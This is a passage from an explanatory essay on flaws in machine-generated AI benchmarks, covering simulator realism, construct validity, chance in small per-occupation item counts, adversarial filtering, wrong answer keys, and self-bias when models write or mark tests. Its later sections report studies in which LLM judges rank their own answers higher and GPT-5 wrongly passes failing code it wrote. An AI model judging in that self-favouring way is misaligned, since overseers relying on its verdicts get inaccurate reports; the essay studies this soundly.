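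### How realistic is the simulated workplace?

Two simulators can also agree because they make the same mistakes about a job. If neither includes the rule that nurses phone the ward before moving a patient, no test-taker will lose marks for skipping the call. A simulator can reproduce only what it has learned about a job, and for neglected jobs that may be very little. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators reproduce the logic of a field but not its real data, and they don't report having anyone who does these jobs check the tasks.

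A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), points out that a task can run perfectly in a simulator that behaves differently from the real system. According to *EnvSimBench* (2026), two earlier projects that used models to simulate tools never defined how closely the simulator matches the real system as something to measure. It also cites evidence that models predict a program's results less accurately as more parts of its state depend on each other. This is worrying for long tasks like OccuBench's, where one action can affect rooms, staff and patients at once.

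Where a real system exists, researchers can compare the simulator with it directly. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for 14 tools from Lark, an office app, which it simulated in code. It took 50 records of real use, half of them failures, recreated the situation before each one, and compared the simulated replies with the real ones. The simulated tools reproduced Lark's specific error messages, while a simpler simulator gave generic ones. This is a much better check than agreement between two simulators, but it requires access to the real system, which researchers lack for most neglected jobs.

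A simulated workplace can be too easy as well as too hard. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, describes a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks, in which many of the simulated users were so polite and forgiving that they created an "easy mode". An agent that fails with an unusually patient customer will probably fail with a real one too, but passing doesn't show that it can handle an ordinary complaint.

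## What counts as a real weakness

GPT-5.4 got none of ORQA's three questions for sheet metal workers right. It may be weak on sheet metal work in general. But the answer keys may also be wrong, the questions may be about rules that sheet metal workers never use, or the pipeline may have happened to pick three rules that GPT-5.4 gets wrong.

A model has a real weakness at a task if it keeps failing fair items for that task, whatever their wording and whoever wrote them. An item is fair if it meets five conditions:

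- The key is right.
- The question gives a competent person enough information to answer it.
- People who do the task need the knowledge or skill that it tests.
- A model that can do the task can also follow the instructions and give its answer in the required form.
- The item requires no ability that the task itself doesn't require.

"Keeps failing" means that the failure rate stays high over many items, not that the model fails every time. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so even a weak model will pass some versions of a question. A model that fails a third of the reasonable wordings of a payroll question has some knowledge of payroll, but its unreliability is a real weakness in a payroll office, because employees phrase their questions differently.

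If a failure isn't a real weakness, there are six other things it could be:

| Explanation | Example | Would new items by other authors remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | A safety limit copied incorrectly from a leaflet | Usually |
| Unanswerable question | GPT-4's garbled question about carbon | Usually |
| A fact nobody in the job needs | A different airline's boarding pay | Only if the authors know the job |
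| Format or prompting | An answer in words where the marking program expects a letter | Not if they use the same format |
| A different ability | A maths problem in a language the model can't read | Not if they use the same language |
| Chance | Three questions about the few rules a model doesn't know | Yes, with enough items |

So a persistent failure counts as a real weakness only if the test is also fair. A model that can't read a language will fail every maths problem in that language, no matter how many people write the problems. Without the fairness requirement, we would conclude that the model is bad at maths.

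### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long ago with personality tests, because a personality trait is a *construct*, something nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models as constructs too. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct.

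In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. A wrong answer could come from poor reasoning, but also from misreading the problem or making an arithmetic mistake. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to rule out arithmetic mistakes. Bean and colleagues would make the calculator part of the benchmark, because otherwise two laboratories can get different scores for the same model.

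They also had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are rough, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But even if the true share using error estimates or tests were twice as high, most of the papers would still not have checked whether luck explained their results.

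Two kinds of evidence support construct validity. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and tests of different abilities should agree less (*discriminant validity*). A simple model shows why this helps to identify a real weakness:

score on a test = constant + weight × ability + error

Each test has its own constant, weight and error, but all the tests measure the same ability. A real weakness is a low value of that ability, so it lowers the score on every test. A wrong answer key is part of one test's error and shouldn't affect the others. This reasoning fails if the tests share their errors. If two generators misread the same leaflet, both of their tests will mark the right answer wrong, and the result will look like low ability. The tests therefore have to come from independent generators, which rules out two models that write from the same documents.

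Discriminant validity is useful for spotting failures of format. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) reports how often open models answered in the wrong format separately from their accuracy. In English, Mistral 7B scored 1.1% on WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense on which guessing would score 50%, and 6.8% on the academic questions of MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Yet it scored 71.9% on yes-or-no questions about short passages and 41.6% on GSM8K. A lack of common sense could not push a score that far below guessing. The low scores occurred on multiple-choice tests of unrelated subjects, and the paper confirms that Mistral often broke the format.

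Other models broke the required answer format mainly in one language. Llama 3.1 8B did so mostly in Bengali, so counting its unreadable answers as wrong would overstate how much worse it understands Bengali than English. Counting them as wrong is still fair when the task requires the right format, for example when a payroll program has to read the model's output.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from cognitive science between *competence*, which is what a person, animal or machine knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, know something about gravity. When psychologists show them objects that float without support, they stare at these for longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating ones to fall. Babies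 still drop their favourite toys, which looks like ignorance of gravity but happens because they have poor control of their hands.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

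Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Other researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge pairs of shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Blurred vision couldn't explain this, and neither could awkward answer options, because the only choices were "same" and "different". He concludes that the networks really lacked the ability.

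The danger in this approach is that someone can always suggest one more obstacle, such as a bad prompt or too little time to reason, and then no failure would ever count as a weakness. A reasonable rule, drawn from Nim's case, is that anyone who blames an obstacle should name it, so that others can remove it and repeat the test. AutoBencher's ban on step-by-step reasoning is one such obstacle for its maths questions. If a model still fails without the obstacle, we can conclude that it lacks the ability, at least until somebody finds a fair version of the test that it passes. One such success is stronger evidence than many failures, provided that neither luck nor memorisation explains it.

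Users often care more about performance (how often a model succeeds) than competence (whether it can succeed at all). Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which repeated attempts showed that models could do the tasks but rarely did. This is encouraging for a developer, who may be able to make those successes common, but it doesn't help a company that gets a wrong payslip nine times out of ten. So a claim about a weakness should include the conditions under which it was observed, such as "with an ordinary prompt and one attempt".

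### A sum in Bemba

More than 30% of Zambians speak Bemba as a first or second language, according to *BIG-C* (2023), and no other language in the country has as many speakers. Yet when that paper came out, there wasn't a single dataset dedicated to translating it. Suppose that a model gets the following problem right in English and wrong in Bemba:

A trader buys 12 trays of eggs for 45 kwacha each and sells them all for 660 kwacha. How much profit does she make?

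The trays cost 540 kwacha, so the answer is 120. Suppose also that the same thing happens with many other problems, so chance isn't the explanation. Does the model have a real weakness?

A model that passes arithmetic items in English but fails them in Bemba may well have a real weakness at answering maths questions in Bemba. Reading Bemba is part of that task, so the items test it fairly, and a trader in Lusaka who gets the wrong profit doesn't care which step went wrong. The model isn't weak at arithmetic, though, since it passes the English items, and the Bemba items aren't a fair test of arithmetic because they also require Bemba. The same failures can therefore show a real weakness at one task and be an artefact at another, and nobody can tell which without first stating the task.

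The Bemba text also has to be right. If the translator left out the word "each", all 12 trays together would cost 45 kwacha and the profit would be 615. A model that answered 615 would have understood the Bemba correctly, but the test would mark it wrong. The definition therefore requires several people who know Bemba to write or check the problems.

If the failure persists, a developer needs to know its cause. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traces most of the gap between languages to failures in understanding the question, and defines understanding as turning the question into the language the model reasons in, usually English. When the researchers supplied that understanding, the gap nearly disappeared for both easy and hard problems. If Bemba follows this pattern, the model needs more training in Bemba, and more practice at arithmetic would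 help little.

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that models generally do better when they reason in English, but that a substantial share of their remaining errors come from mistranslating the question and wouldn't have occurred if they had reasoned in the original language. The paper used GPT-4o-mini to identify these errors, so the exact share depends on that model's ability in the languages. Still, both papers suggest that the weakness is in language rather than mathematics. So does the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which finds that GPT-4o understands Wolof less well than Zulu or Hausa, languages with more training text.

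To separate language from mathematics, researchers need the same problems in both languages, and enough of them. *BanglaMATH* (2025) translated 60 Bangla school problems into English, and two models each did about 6.5% better on the English versions. That is a difference of about four problems, so luck could explain much of it, although the paper treats it as a significant bias. AfriMGSM is better designed. People translated its 250 problems from GSM8K into 16 African languages, so a difference between languages can't come from harder mathematics. But Bemba is not among the 15 languages that *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) names when describing the test.

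### Three occupations with no right answers

Chance is the easiest explanation to check, because we can calculate how many failures it would produce. ORQA has about four items for each of its 116 occupations, and GPT-5.4 got 60.3% right overall. Imagine a model with a 60% chance of getting any item right, whatever the occupation, so that it has no weak occupations at all. With four items, its chance of getting them all wrong is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The expected number of occupations with a score of zero is then

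116 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 3

GPT-5.4's three reported zeros were for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens. Krishnan and colleagues call these "specific blind spots", but a model with no blind spots would be expected to produce about as many zeros.

The number of items varies by occupation, which changes the calculation somewhat. Actuaries have four items and the other two occupations have three each. With three items, the chance of a zero is 6.4%. Luck alone would produce between two and five zeros among the 106 occupations with at least three items, which include these three, depending on how the items are spread. The other ten occupations have one or two items each and would add roughly two to four more zeros.

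Krishnan and colleagues don't give the total number of zeros. However, their table of GPT-5.4's complete failures also includes physicists, for whom it scored 8%. They would hardly have needed that example if there had been other zeros among the 106, so GPT-5.4 probably had only three, which is well within what luck would produce.

GPT-5.4 may not know about sheet metal work, but three wrong answers are very weak evidence that it doesn't. Luck can also make a model look strong. With four items per occupation, the imaginary model would get a perfect score in about 14 of the 106 occupations, so GPT-5.4's perfect score on the three items for financial managers is weak evidence that it is good at their work.

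Each model answered every item three times, so GPT-5.4's nine wrong answers for sheet metal workers came from only three items. The repeated answers aren't independent, so the chance of getting them all wrong is closer to about 1 in 16, the figure for three separate items, than to about 1 in 3,800, the figure for nine. A model that hasn't learned a rule will usually get it wrong every time, so repeating the question mostly measures how consistent the model is. The item scores support this, as the 15 models together were right at least 80% of the time on 38% of the items and at most 20% of the time on another 40%. GPT-5.4 mostly gets a question right every time or wrong every time, so the luck lies in which questions the pipeline happened to write for each occupation.

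Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored zero in all three occupations, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero in two of them. Both models answered the same questions, so these zeros mean little for the same reason.

Luck matters even more when items share a source. Suppose all three items come from one document, which a model either knows or doesn't. The model then gets all three right or all three wrong, and the chance of a zero is 40% instead of 6.4%. ORQA limits any one publisher to 30% of an occupation's items, with a higher limit for some federal regulators. But the 30% limit can't be met with only three items, because each is a third of the total. The paper doesn't list the sources of the items for these three occupations.

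Sources also recur across occupations. OSHA's website supplied 47 of the 480 items, so a model that recalls OSHA's limits poorly could score badly in several manual jobs because of that one weakness. Krishnan and colleagues allow for related items in the margins of error on their overall scores by treating each occupation as a single unit, but this doesn't make the score for any one occupation more reliable.

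If a test had nine items from unrelated sources for each of the 106 occupations, only about one such test in 36 would include an occupation where the model got all nine wrong by luck. A model with such a result would probably have a real weakness in that occupation, provided the items were fair.

### The worst of 40 topics

A search for weaknesses has a further problem with luck, because it deliberately picks the most extreme result. Suppose that a search tries 40 topics with 50 items each, and that the model's true accuracy is 75% on every one. Its score on a single topic will vary by about

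√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 50) = 0.061

or six percentage points. The lowest of 40 such scores is, on average, 2.16 times that far below the true value, which gives 62%. (This treats the scores as a smooth bell curve. Counting whole questions gives 61%.) The search would therefore report a topic on which the model seems 13 or 14 points worse than usual, although it is equally good at all of them.

Writing fresh items on the chosen topic and scoring the model on those alone removes the bias. The search picked the topic partly because the model happened to score low on the first 50 items. Chance is as likely to raise its score on new items as to lower it, so its average score on them will be 75%. Even 50 fresh items are enough, though the result will still vary by six points in either direction. Combining them with the old items reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

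AutoBencher's final test may not have used only fresh items. Once the search had picked a topic, Li and colleagues ran the generation again to collect 300 to 500 items, but they don't say whether they removed the original 50. They also set GPT-4 to give the same output for the same input, so the second run could easily have repeated many of the original questions. If all 50 were still there, they would make up 10 to 17% of the larger test. In the example above, that would leave an error of only one or two points.

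But some of the published scores don't look like scores on 300 items. The paper lists each of the 17 models' accuracy to two decimal places. All 17 history scores match a whole number of right answers out of 43, and all 17 economics scores match a whole number out of 42, which would be very unlikely on a test of 300 questions. These scores may come from the original 50 items, with a few removed. The science scores are too close together to come from a test of 50, so the science test was probably larger. The paper's main table doesn't settle how many items each test had, because its difficulty figures differ slightly from those implied by the individual scores. For history, the table gives 0.44, while the best individual score of 53% implies 0.47.

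If the reported scores did come from the original items, luck could account for a good deal of AutoBencher's success. Li and colleagues estimate that, with 50 items, chance shifts novelty by about 0.095, difficulty by 0.039 and separability by 0.022. The combined score multiplies separability by ten, so if these errors are independent, it varies by about 0.24. A run tried roughly 20 topics, and the best of 20 equally good topics would score about 0.45 above their average by chance. By comparison, AutoBencher's history test beat the human-made tests by 0.79.

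The models' ranks are also less secure than they look. In economics, five answers on a 42-question test separated GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came seventh with 60%, from Gemini Pro, which came 15th with 48%.

The questions that people wrote on the same topics were new items by different authors. On these questions, Gemini Pro still ranked low for Fordism but not for the Permian extinction, so luck in the search probably doesn't explain the Fordism result. The topics also turned out to be much easier than the search had suggested. The best model failed 13% of the human-written questions in economics, compared with 32% of GPT-4's. The failure rate fell from 44% to 27% in history and from 48% to 27% in science. Some of that drop may reflect luck in the original search, and some may come from GPT-4's faulty or obscure questions. The people may also have written easier questions, although they were told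 to make them challenging.

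## What happens when items are kept or dropped by how models score

A pipeline that writes items cheaply can produce far more than it needs, so many pipelines test their items on a few models and use the results to decide which items to keep. This is called *filtering*. Items that every model gets right cost money to run and don't help to rank the models, so pipelines drop them. Items that no model gets right are often broken, so some pipelines drop those too. Both rules are sensible, but they change what a score on the finished test means.

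### Two equally able models

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 items correctly. Their errors are independent, so knowing that A failed an item doesn't help predict whether B will. If the test keeps only the 40 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. Anyone who saw only the filtered test would think B was far better.

Real models share many of their errors. If r is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers on all 100 items, then

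B's score on the filtered test = 60% × (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, B scores 30%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both score about 60% on ORQA, have a correlation of 0.94 there. If A and B were that similar, B would score about 4%. Their shared errors would make the ranking fairer by nearly removing the unfair gap, but the scores would be just as misleading, because two models that can do 60% of the task would both appear almost unable to do it.

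A's score of zero won't last either, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose that out of 100 items, A always gets 50 right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. On the first run it fails 40 items, the 30 it always gets wrong and 10 of the other 20. When it takes those 40 again, it gets about five right, or 12.5%, although its ability hasn't changed.

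*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, used a filter of this kind. Contributors were told to submit a question with one exact answer only if every model on a panel that included GPT-4o and o1 got it wrong. They could submit a multiple-choice question even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The paper warns that models will get low but non-zero scores in later runs, partly because their answers vary from run to run.

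### The first criticisms

Bowman and Dahl argued in 2021 that collecting items which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top such a test by making different errors from the model used to filter the items, even if it makes as many overall. They suggest that a developer could do this on purpose by avoiding the data that the filtering model learned from. Filtering also removes items that test skills the filtering model has mastered, even if the task depends on those skills. And since every imperfect model fails something, someone could build a test on which any given imperfect model scores zero.

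They see more promise in contests that compare how hard it is to find each model's failures. In the example above, a tester would need to write about 250 items to find 100 that A fails and about 250 to find 100 that B fails, so the models would score the same.

Later that year, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter four existing language tests. The method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representation of the items, then drops the items that most of the classifiers get right.

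Stronger filters lowered every model's score. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80 and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter. Some of that was probably noise, since the filtered scores were so close together that a few items could change the order.

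### Tests on recent models

Those models were small and trained specially for each test, so the effect might not carry over to today's models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) partly tests this on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Some can be guessed from the four options alone. Ovcharov hid the question, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options in eight random orders, and dropped the items it got right five or more times.

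Haiku's score with the question hidden fell from 38.3% on the full set to 20.4% on the 8,128 items that remained after filtering. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter kept the items on which Haiku tended to pick a wrong option. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still got 51.5% of the remaining items right without seeing the question.

Models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku lost more from the filter. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but it fell to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which chose option A 92% of the time. Chance could produce a correlation of 0.58 among eleven models.

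This filter selects items based on guessing, and it seems to put Haiku at a particular disadvantage only when guessing. When models could see the question, Haiku scored 23 points lower on the kept items than on the dropped ones, but the difference was similar for ten of the other twelve models, at between 16 and 28 points.

A filter can also raise the scores of the models it uses. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only the harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. This could make those families look safer than they are.

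*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) made its filter stricter in steps and found that the models' order hardly changed, which is some evidence that filtering does little harm to rankings. But that experiment varied the filter's strictness, while Phang and colleagues varied which model did the filtering.

### What filtering does to ORQA's scores

ORQA, the test of occupational knowledge, rejects an item if GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all answer it correctly. All three are also among its 15 test-takers. If three equal models each solved 60% of the items independently, all three would solve 21.6% of them. Without those items, each would score

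(60 − 21.6) ÷ (100 − 21.6) = 49%

while an equally good fourth model outside the filter would still score 60%.

On ORQA, the right and wrong answers of GPT-4o mini and Haiku correlate at only 0.07, although most of the other models agree closely. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this low correlation to the filter, which removed the items that all three models got right and therefore removed much of the evidence that they agree.

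An older experiment suggests that this kind of filter lowers the score of the weakest filter model most. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) also kept items that at least one of three models failed. ELECTRA, the weakest of the three on the original test, scored 33.8% on the new one. The other two scored at least 60%, and ALBERT, which the researchers had left out of the filter, scored 68.9%. Most of the items kept are ones that the weakest model failed, and in ORQA that model was presumably GPT-4o mini.

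For the leading models, filtering mainly affects the absolute score. Krishnan and colleagues didn't record how many candidate items each check rejected, so nobody can reconstruct the scores before filtering. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 62.4%, would have solved every rejected item. Its score before filtering would have been 66% if the rule removed a tenth of the candidates, 74% if three tenths and 81% if half. So 62.4% isn't an estimate of how much occupational knowledge Opus has. Krishnan and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to their choice of non-trivial questions.

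Filtering can also hide the differences between occupations that a test is meant to measure. Suppose a pipeline writes 100 items for plumbers and 100 for actuaries, and the small models all solve 70 of the plumbing items but only 10 of the actuarial ones. A stronger model solves all of those and a third of the rest, so it scores 80% for plumbers and 40% for actuaries. If the pipeline drops the items that all the small models solved, the stronger model scores 33% for both.

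ORQA's filter can't have been very thorough, because scores still vary widely between fields and models get 38% of the items right at least 80% of the time. An easy item stays in if one small model gets it wrong once. But the filter may have removed more items in some fields than in others, and comparing scores on the remaining items can't correct for that.

### Filtering for difficulty collects broken items

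Wrong answer keys make items look difficult, so a filter for difficulty tends to keep them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong keys, and that the filter's model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails the 50 faulty items and 190 sound ones. In a test made of the items it fails, 21% have wrong keys, up from 5% of the candidates. This share rises as the model improves. If the model solved 95% of the sound items, more than half of the test would be faulty.

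Phang and colleagues saw an early sign of this in two of their datasets, where five people had labelled each item. The stronger the filter's model, the less those people agreed about the items that remained. Some of these items may have been hard or ambiguous, but others were probably mislabelled.

*Humanity's Last Exam* seems to have the same problem, even though experts wrote its questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the benchmark's physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Developers who filter items for difficulty therefore have good reason to distrust those that no model solves.

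### Tasks that no model solves

When Hu and colleagues built OccuBench, they dropped the tasks that models never solved in trial runs, calling them unsolvable. But a task can be solvable even if models fail it repeatedly. A model that solves a task one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

The rule also deletes sound tasks that no model can do. If people can do such a task, deleting it hides the clearest weakness a test could find.

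Some of the trial runs gave the model a written solution plan, which may have kept some hard tasks from being dropped. Hu and colleagues don't say whether one success with a plan was enough to keep a task. Even if it was, the pipeline's models wrote the plans, so the pipeline would probably still have dropped any task that none of them could plan correctly.

Dropping tasks that no model solves doesn't change how the models rank. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks, another solves 40, and both fail the same 20. Without those 20, they score 75% and 50%, in the same order and ratio as before. The rule is therefore reasonable when the purpose is only to compare. *FUSE* (2026), for example, tests ways of picking the best of 50 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, and leaves out the questions for which none of the answers was right. No way of picking could have succeeded on those.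 But in a test meant to find weaknesses, the 20 dropped tasks may be the most useful ones.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. In many of the others, the question was fine and the marking was wrong, so dropping every unsolved item would discard sound questions that the model had answered correctly. For example, one marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key was √6P/18, which is the same number.

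Agreement between models can help identify suspect items. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) took the medical questions that all twelve of their main models had missed and flagged those on which at least eight had given the same answer. They then inspected the flagged questions for recurring patterns. Such agreement may mean that the answer key is wrong, but models can also make the same mistake, so it is a reason to check an item rather than drop it.

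The items that weaker models fail should more often be sound, because these models have more left to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the best models available when the physicists did their review. OccuBench's pipeline relied on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, so it may well have discarded many sound tasks.

### Alternatives to dropping unsolved items

For some tasks, a program can prove that a solution exists. BenchMeUp, for example, checks that the original fix for each software bug passes the test, which shows that the item is solvable even if every model fails it. Puzzles with computed answers are also known to be solvable.

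In a simulated workplace, a person could attempt each unsolved task to check whether it can be solved. This would take modest effort, because OccuBench's tasks take about 16 tool calls and only the unsolved ones would need checking. The person might need several attempts, because the simulator can respond differently to the same actions. Hu and colleagues also warn that a task solvable with one simulator may be impossible with another, so the check would have to be repeated if the simulator changed.

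Experts can often repair a faulty item. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, physicists working with Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 problems and had to exclude only one. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and it solved all but one of the 49 remaining problems at least once in four attempts. On the corrected versions of two other expert-written sets, it never solved 10 of 116 questions and 3 of 54. The 14 unsolved questions across the three sets are good candidates for real weaknesses, and a rule that automatically drops unsolved items would have removed them all.

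However, reviewing only one model's failures also filters the questions. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues looked for faults only among the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. If an answer key was wrong but GPT-5.6 Sol matched it, the question stayed in, and another model that answered correctly still lost the point. On PHYBench, one of these four benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol went from last of three models to first. Most of that rise probably came from better marking, but the choice of questions to review also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol.

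In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in their bioengineering test. They mixed the 20 multiple-choice questions that were hardest for models with 20 that every model had solved, and asked experts to review all 40 without knowing which were which. This kept the experts from being more lenient with questions because models had solved them, or stricter because models had failed them. The experts flagged 21 questions, which Ye and colleagues withheld before recomputing the scores. The other 340 questions didn't get this second review, so some faults probably remain.

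Publishing results both before and after filtering takes almost no extra work. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, gives separate results for 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends something similar for faulty tasks, which are worth removing even though this changes the score. Removing them raised the average score on all five agent benchmarks it examined, and a stricter standard raised it further.

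A pipeline could also drop most of its easy items without losing the absolute score, by keeping a random one in ten of them and counting each one ten times. If 700 of 1,000 candidates were easy, the test would need only 370 items, 70 easy and 300 harder, and its weighted score would estimate how a model would have done on all 1,000.

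## Models that do better on tests they wrote

A filter can put the models it uses at a disadvantage, but the generator can also distort a test that nobody has filtered. *Self-bias*, the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote or marks, can arise in four ways:

- Choice of questions. A model that has to write a physics test may write mostly about the parts of physics it knows.
- Wording. A model may find a question easier to understand when the phrasing is its own.
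- Wrong keys. A model that believes something false may put it in the key and then give the same answer when it takes the test.
- Marking. A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own.

Errors in an answer key can greatly favor the model that wrote it. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 90 of 100 questions and never miss the same question. If A writes the key, the key contains A's ten mistakes. A then repeats those mistakes when it takes the test and scores 100%. B scores 80%, because it loses marks for its own ten mistakes and for the ten questions that A's key gets wrong. So two equally good models end up 20 points apart. In practice the gap would be smaller, since models don't always repeat their mistakes.

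### How large is the advantage?

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models each write a test of mathematics and a test of language understanding. A model's raw score on its own test means little, because the test may simply be easy, so they used

relative performance = the model's score ÷ the average score of a set of reference models

and defined self-bias as a model's relative performance on its own test minus its relative performance on a human-made test. Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-made test, where the reference models average 60%, and 84% on its own test, where they average 70%. Its relative performance rises from 1.10 to 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10.

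The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 70%, that is about seven and four percentage points, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

The training data of some models seems to have included the human-made tests used for comparison, which raised those models' scores on the tests and made their self-bias look too small. This distorts the figures for individual models but not the two averages, because the seven models were also the reference models. Their relative performance therefore averages exactly 1 on any test, and the distortions cancel out.

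To find out where the advantage comes from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

| Source | What the model being tested contributed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | It reworded human-made questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | It wrote the questions, which o3-mini reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | It wrote the keys for human-made questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

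Wrong answer keys make up 67% of the sum of the three parts of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The parts add up to more than the total (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so they must overlap, and the percentages are only a rough guide.

The second and third rows also call for caution. In the second, OpenAI's o3-mini was used instead of human annotators, because having people rewrite and answer so many questions would have been impractical. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as the model being tested, that row includes part of the effect of wrong keys. The third row uses human-made questions, which may be harder than the ones the models write for themselves. If they are, the models put more mistakes into these keys than into their own tests, and the row overstates the effect of wrong keys. Wrong keys are still probably the largest of the three sources,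 because their measured effect is far larger than the other two.

### Judges and their own answers

These tests had fixed answers and needed no judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied marking, using much newer models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. For every answer, the researchers computed

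bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All the judges see the same answer, so a model gets no credit here for writing good answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured themselves, from 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). A small part of this gap arises because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. Correcting for that reduces the average to about 1.07.

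Showing which model wrote each answer barely changed the result, so hiding the names would not solve the problem. A model probably applies the same standard when it writes answers and when it marks them. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard may be right. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody knows whether it overrates its own answers or the other seven models underrate them. Either way, it is unfair to score all the models by the standard of one of them.

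In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, which a program can check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code if it had written the code itself as it was if an unrelated model had. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 made few errors, with 97% of its verdicts correct. For most of the other judges, the ratio was below 2. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the code and misread it again when it judged the code. The same mechanism would be at work when a model writes a wrong answer key and later gives the same wrong answer on the test.

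In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the apparent self-preference is confusion. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half the results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the models were older and smaller than those in the medical study, so the control might remove less of the effect in current judges.

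*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that style matters. It used a task with no right answer, in which models made selections instead of writing text. Judges that weren't told which model had made a selection showed no preference for their own. But they scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

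### Translation tests in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish

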